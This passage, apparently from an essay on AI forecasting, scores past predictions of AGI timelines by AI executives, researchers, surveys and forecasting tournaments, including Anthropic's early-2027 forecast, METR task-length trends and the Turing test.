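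Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the opposite complaint, that people revised their forecasts too far. He had second thoughts after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings on how fast AI is speeding up AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly accept that AI could speed up this research, but doubt that an AI superhuman at it would soon master everything else, because it would still need data from other fields. METR's report has no evidence on whether it would. He also suspects that much of the acceleration comes from a larger supply of computing power for experiments, as opposed to training. If he is right about that, most of the November revisions were wrong for the same reason, and the number of them was not evidence that they were correct.

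Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement and uncertainty gives a rough check on whether Kokotajlo has been overreacting. His probability that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 was at least 50 per cent in January 2025, when his median was 2027. It was 25 per cent by the spring of 2026 and 23 per cent in August. If it was 50 per cent again in November, the middle of the group's range, the squared changes add up to about 0.14. Settling the question from 50 per cent adds 0.25 on average, for a total of 0.39. A rational forecaster who starts at 50 per cent should expect 0.25. Kokotajlo's total is higher, but well within what luck can produce for one person and one question.

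On Patel's podcast at the end of November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil still had a median of 2040 for full automation, while others had moved to 2027. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. The two agreed that this difference wasn't huge and that either probability justified a serious plan, although their medians were more than a decade apart.

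## What the leaders of AI companies have said

Leaders of AI companies give shorter horizons than almost anyone else, and their forecasts reach many more people than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla, SpaceX and the maker of the AI model Grok, has given dates often enough to test for a constant horizon, and since 2024 his has stayed almost constant. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have given fewer dates, and whether their horizons have stayed constant depends on how one interprets words like "could".

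An "as early as" date and a median can come from the same forecast. An executive who agreed with the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 could truthfully say that machines able to do every task might come "as early as 2027", and few listeners would guess that the executive's median was twenty years later.

### Musk's dates

Musk told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would soon be "vastly smarter than humans", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020). The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes a tweet he posted in May 2022. Fortune (2024) and Quartz covered his April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in which he gave several dates. NDTV quoted his remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The last two rows of the table come from Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything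 Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* and Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

| When | Wording | Event | Implied date | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | "less than five years from now" | AI vastly smarter than humans | By July 2025 | Under 5 |
| May 2022 | "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" | AGI | By 2029 | Up to about 7 |
| April 2024 | "probably around the end of next year" | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 1.7 |
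| April 2024 | "Like within two years" | AI smarter than the smartest human | By April 2026 | 2 |
| April 2024 | Within five years | AI exceeds all humans together | By April 2029 | 5 |
| January 2026 | "might", "by the end of this year" | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | "no later than next year" | The same | By the end of 2027 | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | "call it 5 years from now" | AI smarter than all of humanity collectively | 2030 or 2031 | 5 |
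| August 2026 | "by the end of next year" | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 1.3 |
| September 2026 | End of 2027 or 2028 | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | 1.3 to 2.3 |

Between 2020 and 2024, the latest date Musk gave for AI smarter than a human moved only from July 2025 to April 2026, a slope of about 0.2 years per year, while the horizon shrank from five years to two. The true slip was probably larger, because his 2020 forecast was for AI "vastly smarter than humans", a higher bar than the "smarter than the smartest human" of his 2024 forecast.

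His predicted date began to move later once it was close. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any human within two years, and in January 2026 he expected it no later than the end of 2027, which was 1.9 years away. The latest date he allowed for had moved 1.7 years in 1.8 years, a slope of 0.97. For AI smarter than all of humanity together, he gave five years on both occasions, so the slope is 1. *Fortune* reported the January 2026 forecast as "by 2030", and if that means the start of 2030, the slope falls to about 0.4.

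*Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported another five-year forecast from Musk in July 2026. If he meant humanity's combined intelligence, his horizon was still constant, but if he meant a single person's, he moved the date more than three years earlier in the five weeks before his August post.

Other pairs of statements show less slippage. In April 2024, Musk said AI would "probably" reach this level by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he said it "might" do so by the end of that year. His date moved one year later over 1.8 years, a slope of 0.56, so the predicted arrival came nearer. But this compares a date he thought probable with one he thought only possible, which makes the slip look smaller than it was.

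Marcus accuses Musk of quietly pushing the date back from 2025 to 2027, comparing the April 2024 "probably" date with the August 2026 post. The slope between them is 0.83. However, the two predictions are for different events. The August post excludes physical work but predicts superhuman performance at everything digital, which is arguably harder than being smarter than any one person, the event predicted in April 2024. Musk's January statements support the accusation better because they predict the same event as in April 2024. They also show that Musk did not think AI had met his earlier date, since he gave a new one.

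The 2022 tweet is the hardest to interpret. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, took it to mean that AGI would "most likely" be here by 2029. If 2029 was Musk's central estimate, he postponed the date by about four years between 2020 and 2022, then brought it forward by three or four by 2024. But someone who would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029 may well expect it in 2025, and if Musk did, he neither postponed the date nor brought it forward.

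### Altman, Hassabis and Huang

Statements by Altman, Hassabis and Huang are less suited to the slope test, either because the predicted event changes from one statement to the next or because the statements are too close together in time.

| Who and when | Wording | Event | Implied date | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, May 2023 | "a few years, maybe within a decade" | AGI | 2026 to 2033 | About 3 to 10 |
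| Huang, November 2023 | Within five years | AI competitive with people on tests | By late 2028 | 5 |
| Huang, March 2024 | In five years | AI does well on every test set for people | Early 2029 | 5 |
| Altman, September 2024 | "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence, as a possibility | About 2030 to 2035 | 5.5 to 11 |
| Hassabis, early 2025 | Probably three to five years | AGI | 2028 to 2030 | 3 to 5 |
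| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | A goal | Autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 | 2.4 |
| Altman, September 2026 | "Now I think it may happen" | A short-term path to superintelligence | None | None |
| Altman, December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | The singularity | None | None |

Altman published the phrase about a few thousand days in an essay, and the dates in the table assume he meant between 2,000 and 4,000 days. Fortune (2025) discussed the phrase the following January, when Altman also wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The Decoder reported the 2028 goal, which Altman presented with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki said of the company's dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

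Altman's statements clearly point to a shorter timeline for superintelligence, though the rate of change can't be calculated. In September 2026 he told *TIME* that a year earlier he had not expected OpenAI to be on a short-term path to superintelligence. Marcus objects that thirteen months before the interview, Altman had said GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since matching a PhD falls well short of superintelligence.

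Altman's latest statement can't be tested because, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the singularity has no agreed threshold and no set date. Altman said on the same podcast that it was hard to have an intuition about how quickly models much smarter than people would achieve things. He has probably shortened his forecast by moving from "a few thousand days" to "the eve", but he has also stopped giving a number that could turn out wrong.

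Hassabis gave the first range in the table at a *Wall Street Journal* event. Between 2023 and 2025, his nearest date moved later by about two years, a slope of 1.2, and his furthest moved earlier by three years, a slope of −1.8. The middle of the range moved only from late 2029 to early 2029. He seems to have become more certain of roughly the same date. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, had been doing the same since 2011.

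Huang gave a horizon of five years at a *New York Times* conference and again at Stanford University three months later, so the slope is about 1. But anyone who rounds to the nearest five years would give the same answer twice in three months, so the two forecasts are not evidence that he habitually postpones the date.

### Anthropic's forecast of early 2027

Anthropic's date is the best one to follow closely because the company put it in a document to the US government and defined the event it predicted. As of late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt knew of no other AI company with an official date for anything like AGI.

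Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI". Its March 2025 submission on US policy (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The system could use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. The company compared this to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei had set out a similar idea in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which has the same title as the book chapter on Kurzweil. In his version, the system could run as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

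Anthropic and Amodei have worded the date in several ways.

| When | Wording | Kind of date | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | "could come as early as 2026" | Earliest | 2026 |
| March 2025, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Earliest | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| March 2025, web announcement | "we expect" | Central | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| March 2025, submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Near-certain | By January 2029 |
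| January 2026, essay | Could be two years away | Possible | By about January 2028 |
| June 2026, essay | "only a year or two longer" | Likely, on a condition | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The confident version comes from Anthropic's web page announcing the submission. The page cites Amodei's essay as its source, but Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and that there were ways it could take much longer. Anthropic therefore published both a cautious date and a confident one for the same event within one month, and people usually quote the confident one.

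In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to turn the prediction into something checkable. From the company's descriptions he inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do nearly all the scientific research that a company in most fields could do remotely;
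- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, though not all of them at once, because there might not be enough computing power.

He proposed counting the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could not do these things by the start of July 2027. The first ability matters most, because staff at AI companies could judge it quickly. "Early 2027" might mean the first four months, but he allowed six. He also assumed that "we expect" meant a probability of about 50 per cent, though he noted that "could" might mean only 25 per cent.

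Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 per cent. His main reason was that the trend in METR's task time horizon pointed to much slower progress, with AI completing tasks of about 16 hours half the time, and tasks of three hours 80 per cent of the time, by the end of 2026. Powerful AI by early 2027 would require AI to have taken over engineering at the companies by then. He also expected a long tail of awkward skills to delay full automation, and thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after automated engineering.

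He considered several ways the trend might mislead. AI could speed up its own development, but he thought the speedup would have to be massive and come very soon. A major breakthrough could also break the trend, but he thought these came roughly once a decade in software engineering. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself, since AI had hardly been able to work as a software agent eighteen months earlier. But he thought that even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

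To avoid waiting until July 2027, he worked backwards from a completion date of March 2027, shortening the remaining steps in the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60 per cent of their length.

| By | What should have happened if powerful AI is to arrive in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and completes most day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI completes most two-week tasks |
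| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI completes most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row. If events instead kept pace with the timetable through June, he planned to raise his estimate for early 2027 to about 15 per cent.

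Progress seems to have been faster than he expected. METR's November study of Anthropic implies that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had estimated that engineers working ten times as fast might produce about the same speed-up. If all the gain came through engineering, Anthropic's engineers were already beyond the September row. This conversion is rough because AI may also have contributed research ideas and the 1.7 figure is uncertain.

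The timetable's last steps still look late. When Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts in November, they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and most of their methods put its arrival in July or later. Greenblatt considers powerful AI more capable than a superhuman AI researcher. The chance that Anthropic meets his July deadline therefore now seems well above 6 per cent, but still below the 50 per cent that "we expect" suggests.

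Amodei's forecast has also changed. Semafor summarised *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) as arguing that powerful AI could be two years away. According to SiliconANGLE, he also wrote there that the critical period for building it was "very likely" to fall within the next several years. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate an AI's abilities to the computing power used to train it, held for another year or two.

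The central estimate of March 2025 was around the turn of 2027. If the June estimate means one year, the slope since March 2025 is about 0.35, and AI has come closer by Amodei's account. If it means two years, the slope is 1.14 and the horizon has grown slightly. The middle of the June range gives 0.75. The near-certain date, January 2029, hasn't moved, and the whole June range falls before it. The company has kept its date, let it slip slowly or pushed it back by more than a year per year, depending on which of its statements one compares.

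Neither outcome in July will settle much about bias. If powerful AI hasn't arrived, the result will favour Greenblatt's 6 per cent estimate over a 50 per cent forecast by 0.94 to 0.50, or less than two to one. If it has, the result will favour the company by 0.50 to 0.06, or more than eight to one. Greenblatt also says nobody should draw too much from one failed 50 per cent forecast, but he wants the people who made it to admit the miss and revise.

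The date might also slip because the company slows down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and he argued for slowing the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

In March 2025 Amodei also made a shorter-range forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In late 2025 Greenblatt believed that the 90 per cent forecast had not come true, though the matter was complicated. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is weaker than "essentially all".

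### Do executives keep the date away on purpose?

AI companies need money, staff and customers now for products they hope to finish later. Critics argue that this gives company leaders a reason to predict AGI soon enough to excite investors, but not so soon that anyone can check the prediction before the next funding round. Bostrom explains the twenty-year horizon similarly, but in terms of a researcher's career rather than investors' patience.

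Marcus says Musk's forecasts err "invariably" in the direction that raises his share price, and blames reporters for repeating them without looking at Musk's record. *Fortune* similarly observed in 2024 that Musk's forecasts are often premature when he has something to sell. He had been promising self-driving Teslas for years, had promised a flight to Mars by 2024, and delivered the Cybertruck more than two years late.

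Wadhwa and Marcus offered Musk a $500,000 bet against his 2029 date, and Marcus says he has since offered a million dollars twice without getting a reply. Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubts his forecast, because these sums are trivial to him.

The commercial motive doesn't fit every statement. Musk first gave a five-year horizon in 2020, three years before he founded the company that makes Grok, and he was warning that things would become "unstable or weird". The January 2025 *Fortune* article reports that Altman asked fans to lower their expectations. In 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for limits on how fast AI improves itself, which is hard to explain if they give dates only to sell more AI. Amodei complains that such warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

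A near date can also support a political argument. Amodei used the idea of a critical period to argue against selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic's 2025 date appeared in a submission that asked for tighter export controls. Amodei may sincerely believe the date and still have reasons to mention it often.

Selection is a simpler explanation for executives' early dates. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found a company to build it, so the heads of AI companies would give early dates even if none of them exaggerated. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, discusses both selection and the incentive to hype. It still gives the executives some weight because they know most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they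 expect, but perhaps only by a few years.

Forecasters with no product to sell also brought their dates forward. 80,000 Hours compared company leaders with AI researchers, the Metaculus community and two groups of superforecasters, and concluded that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. In March 2025, when Anthropic expected powerful AI around the turn of 2027, Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and had nothing to promote, had a median of 2028 for AGI. Outsiders listen to insiders, so their agreement isn't fully independent, but with only a year between the two dates, salesmanship can explain little of Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic's date was twenty years earlier than the surveyed researchers' median of 2047.

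The researchers did worse on one forecast that can already be checked. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, and a year later they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could do it by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. The researchers had no company to promote, yet their 2022 forecast was at least three years too late.

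## Nearer forecasts that have already been scored

The Python forecast comes from a list of 32 smaller milestones that AI Impacts put to researchers in 2016, alongside its questions about human-level AI. The milestones ranged from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. For each one, researchers gave the years by which they thought AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of achieving it. Many of those years have now passed, so we can check whether the forecasts were too early or too late.

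### The 2016 milestones

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) calculated that the surveyed researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of the 32 milestones by early 2023, and judged that it had reached ten. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If all their dates had been 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times nearer, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. So in early 2023 there was no sign that their dates were generally too early or too late.

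A few months later the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the list year by year and agreed. The researchers had said AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. The only milestone that fell outside their 90 per cent range was beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been sure AI would do by then.

AI Impacts asked about the same milestones again in 2022, and those forecasts did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine sooner than the new median and none on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had placed between four and ten years away. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as 2027 for poker good enough to win the World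 Series, a level a program had reached in 2019.

Deciding when AI first did something takes judgement. Alexander's judges dated simple Python programs to 2021, while 80,000 Hours says 2023 or 2024.

Alexander suspects that, much as in the joke about fusion, many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard but solvable problem, and that the same number sounded right in both 2016 and 2022. Over those six years, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is a slope of 0.5, halfway between a fixed date (0) and a constant horizon (1).

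That average doesn't show how many of the median dates in his figures were exactly five or ten years away. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. The table groups the milestones by how far off they seemed in 2016.

| Distance in 2016 | Number of milestones | Typical change in the date by 2022 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
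| Up to 6 years | 9 | 5.5 years later | 0.9 |
| 7 to 9 years | 4 | 3.5 years later | 0.6 |
| 10 years | 15 | 1 year later | 0.2 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 19 years earlier | −3.2 |

The nearest milestones stayed almost the same number of years away. This was partly unavoidable, because their forecast dates had arrived by 2022 and any milestone AI had not reached needed a new date. But forecasts for the most distant milestones moved decades earlier, and by 2022 all but one of the 32 milestones were forecast to be between two and ten years away. The researchers seem to have drifted towards "five or ten years" from both directions.

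The exception was proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. The median forecast for this was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. AI has since proved theorems of that standard, so the first forecast was about forty years too late and the second about eleven.

### Forecasts with prizes, and forecasts for a single year

Surveyed researchers have little reason to think hard about each answer, but forecasters competing for money do. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, commissioned a Metaculus tournament with prize money and 111 questions about AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Over all the questions together, the true result landed about equally often in each tenth of the forecasters' predicted range,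 as it should if forecasters have no bias.

Errors in opposite directions again cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that the last two are very informative about AI, since the supercomputer rankings used in the questions mostly cover machines that run scientific simulations. The forecasts did better than an even spread of probability across the possible outcomes only about 70 per cent of the time, and they scored well below Metaculus's average on other subjects.

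The 421 people in the AI Digest survey had a harder test in one respect, because they were forecasting 2025, a year of unusually fast change. Epoch AI gives their median forecasts and the results. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was under way.

| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
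| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
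| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest proportional error was on public concern about technology, which they put at more than three times its actual level. They also expected only about half the revenue the companies reached, even though they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone else. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have grown to only $19.2 billion at the fastest rate many of them assumed.

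Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these questions than those who expected it later. The two groups can predict the same benchmark scores for next year while disagreeing about what those scores imply for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose dates for AGI differ partly because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to AGI than Lifland does. A good one-year record therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's date for AGI.

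Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the eighteen months to October 2026, and counted himself among those who had underestimated progress. In March 2025 he had published figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and AI exceeded them. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen.

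### The length of tasks in 2026

METR's task time horizon is now the measure that forecasters use most for short-range predictions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to each AI's results to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 or 80 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the AI can do, not how long it works, and the AI usually finishes much faster than that.

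When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was about one month of progress short of the experts' forecast, even at the speed they had assumed.

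The panel's forecast assumed too slow a pace. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, and spreading those over the eight and a half months left in the year gives a doubling time of about seven months. That matches the long-run average of 210 days given in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), but the same post says the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025. The horizon also passed Greenblatt's own forecast for the end of 2026, three hours, in May.

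Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among the 421 in the 2025 survey, made the same kind of mistake with more data. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours at 50 per cent success by December, a figure she had raised a little in case progress had sped up. She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By then Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from 5 for the best model when she made the forecast, and she now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

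Forecasts that expected progress too soon are rarer in these records, but Greenblatt's post contains one. Earlier in 2025, he thought there were reasonably good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. AI passed eight hours the following February, roughly six months later than those arguments implied.

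How much we can learn from these scores depends on the measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times barely changes the doubling time, but that an individual horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Neither problem excuses the panel's error, because the panel was forecasting the number METR would publish, but both make it harder to infer a date for AGI from the trend.

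Since May, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, so Cotra's 24 hours was beyond what the original test could reliably measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. But when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

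The gap between tests and ordinary work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extended METR's trend to September 2026 and got tasks of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies gave about twelve and nine minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from other test scores, and he had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both. Even so, the factor of 2.3 is far too small to explain an error of that size.

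### How fast reality ran against *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project first averaged over categories of prediction and estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in its scenario. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead, they got 75 or 84 per cent, depending on the kind of average. In August 2026 the project settled on a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

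Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but those for the middle of 2026 did worse. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by then, which doesn't seem to have happened. The group says its biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey it had chosen as a measure. AI's speed-up of software work was also well behind schedule, which the group now attributes partly to having overestimated the initial speed-up.

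At a pace of 75 per cent, the world covers only nine months of the scenario each year. If the forecasters re-date the rest of the scenario every year, always assuming that it will run at the original speed from then on, every later event moves back three months a year. That is a slope of 0.25, and the whole range of paces gives slopes between 0.1 and 0.3. With a slope in that range, the forecast date still gets at least eight months closer each year. Forecasters who correct for the slower speed would move the date once and then keep it.

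The authors scored their own forecasts and chose which predictions to count. Outsiders can check many of the figures, but not METR's November estimate for Anthropic, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario by Lifland and colleagues' calculation. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

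### Where forecasts ran early and where they ran late

Overall, these forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at text, code, mathematics, hacking and using computers, and how quickly company revenue would grow. They overestimated how quickly robots and game-playing programs would improve and how quickly governments and the public would react.

The way companies train AI is probably part of the reason. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, and for robots, which have to practise in the physical world or an imperfect simulation of it. Forecasters in 2016 could hardly have known which method would succeed. Those who underestimated Cybench scores in 2025 did know the method, but they were still wrong,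 partly because some didn't extend the existing trend and partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

The forecasters of the 1960s had almost none of these checks. Most gave a single distant date, so Simon could learn little from his 1960 forecast of "within twenty years" until 1980. He also made shorter forecasts that failed, including the one for chess and a 1957 forecast that computers would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Someone scoring these in 1970 could have seen that Simon expected progress too soon, but nobody was collecting many forecasts with probabilities and grading them.

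Simon's forecast about theorems was decades too early, but the one researchers made in 2016 was about forty years too late. This counts against the idea that AI forecasters are always too optimistic. It doesn't show that current forecasts for AGI are also too late, because stricter definitions of AGI include areas where AI has lagged, such as physical work and judgement.

### The Turing test

Turing forecast that by 2000 a computer would fool three in ten interrogators after five minutes of questioning. This is the oldest forecast that can now be scored. It arguably came true in 2014, when a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. Judges could blame many of its odd answers on the boy's age and imperfect English, and few researchers were impressed.

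Language models passed as human more convincingly. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found in 2024 that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54 per cent of five-minute conversations. A year later they ran a stricter test, in which each participant talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases. Turing was right that machines would pass as human, but his date was about a quarter of a century too early.

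Hardly anyone announced that human-level AI had arrived, and the details of the experiment explain why. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36 per cent without that instruction. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, scored 23 per cent, seven points short of Turing's threshold. Participants tended to judge by tone and small talk, which are much easier to copy than the rest of what people do.

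Models far stronger than GPT-4.5 still fall short elsewhere. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that Epoch AI had given six models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Forecasters have also stopped using Turing's version of the test. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires each judge to question the machine for two hours. The Metaculus question on general AI also requires a two-hour test, as one of four conditions.

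### When the definition moves

To people who doubt the sceptics, this looks like moving the goalposts. Each time AI passes a test, people decide that the test never measured intelligence. If they do this regularly, the predicted date of human-level AI can recede indefinitely even while AI improves as fast as anyone hoped.

The predicted date for human-level AI can keep moving later even when forecasters judge AI's progress correctly. Suppose AI's ability rises by 10 points a year and stood at 50 in 2020, when people would have called 100 points human-level. A forecaster who extends the trend says 2025. Ability does reach 100 in 2025, but people now require 150, so the new date is 2030. If they had raised the requirement only to 125, the new date would be the middle of 2027. In general, the slope, meaning the number of years the predicted date moves for each year that passes, is the speed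 at which the requirement rises divided by the speed at which AI improves. When the two speeds are equal, the slope is 1 and the horizon is constant.

Forecasters can also lower their requirements. In 2020 Cotra gave a median estimate of 2052 for AI that could do everything as well as people, and two years later she moved it to 2040. By Alexander's account, one of her four reasons was that she had lowered her standard for what counted as such AI. Kokotajlo's decision in 2026 that an AI would need a shorter time horizon to replace programmers had the same effect.

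Switching definitions moves a forecast date only once, and often not very far. In 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected one to five years to pass between an AI that met the site's two main definitions of general AI and one that could beat people at everything. Changing definitions could keep human-level AI the same number of years away only if people kept raising the requirement, decade after decade.

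The history only partly supports that. People did stop treating chess and short conversations as tests of intelligence once machines passed them. But the demanding definitions are old. Simon's 1960 phrase, "any work that a man can do", sets about as high a standard as the question AI Impacts put to researchers in 2016. Anyone who kept to Simon's wording would not have had to change their definition as machines passed the easier tests.

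Fixing the definition in advance also has a drawback. The Metaculus question has kept the same conditions since 2020, so its dates are comparable from year to year, but an AI able to do all office work would not count until a robot could assemble a model car. A definition can also disappear. Forecasters in the 2025 survey gave a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people too well, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast.
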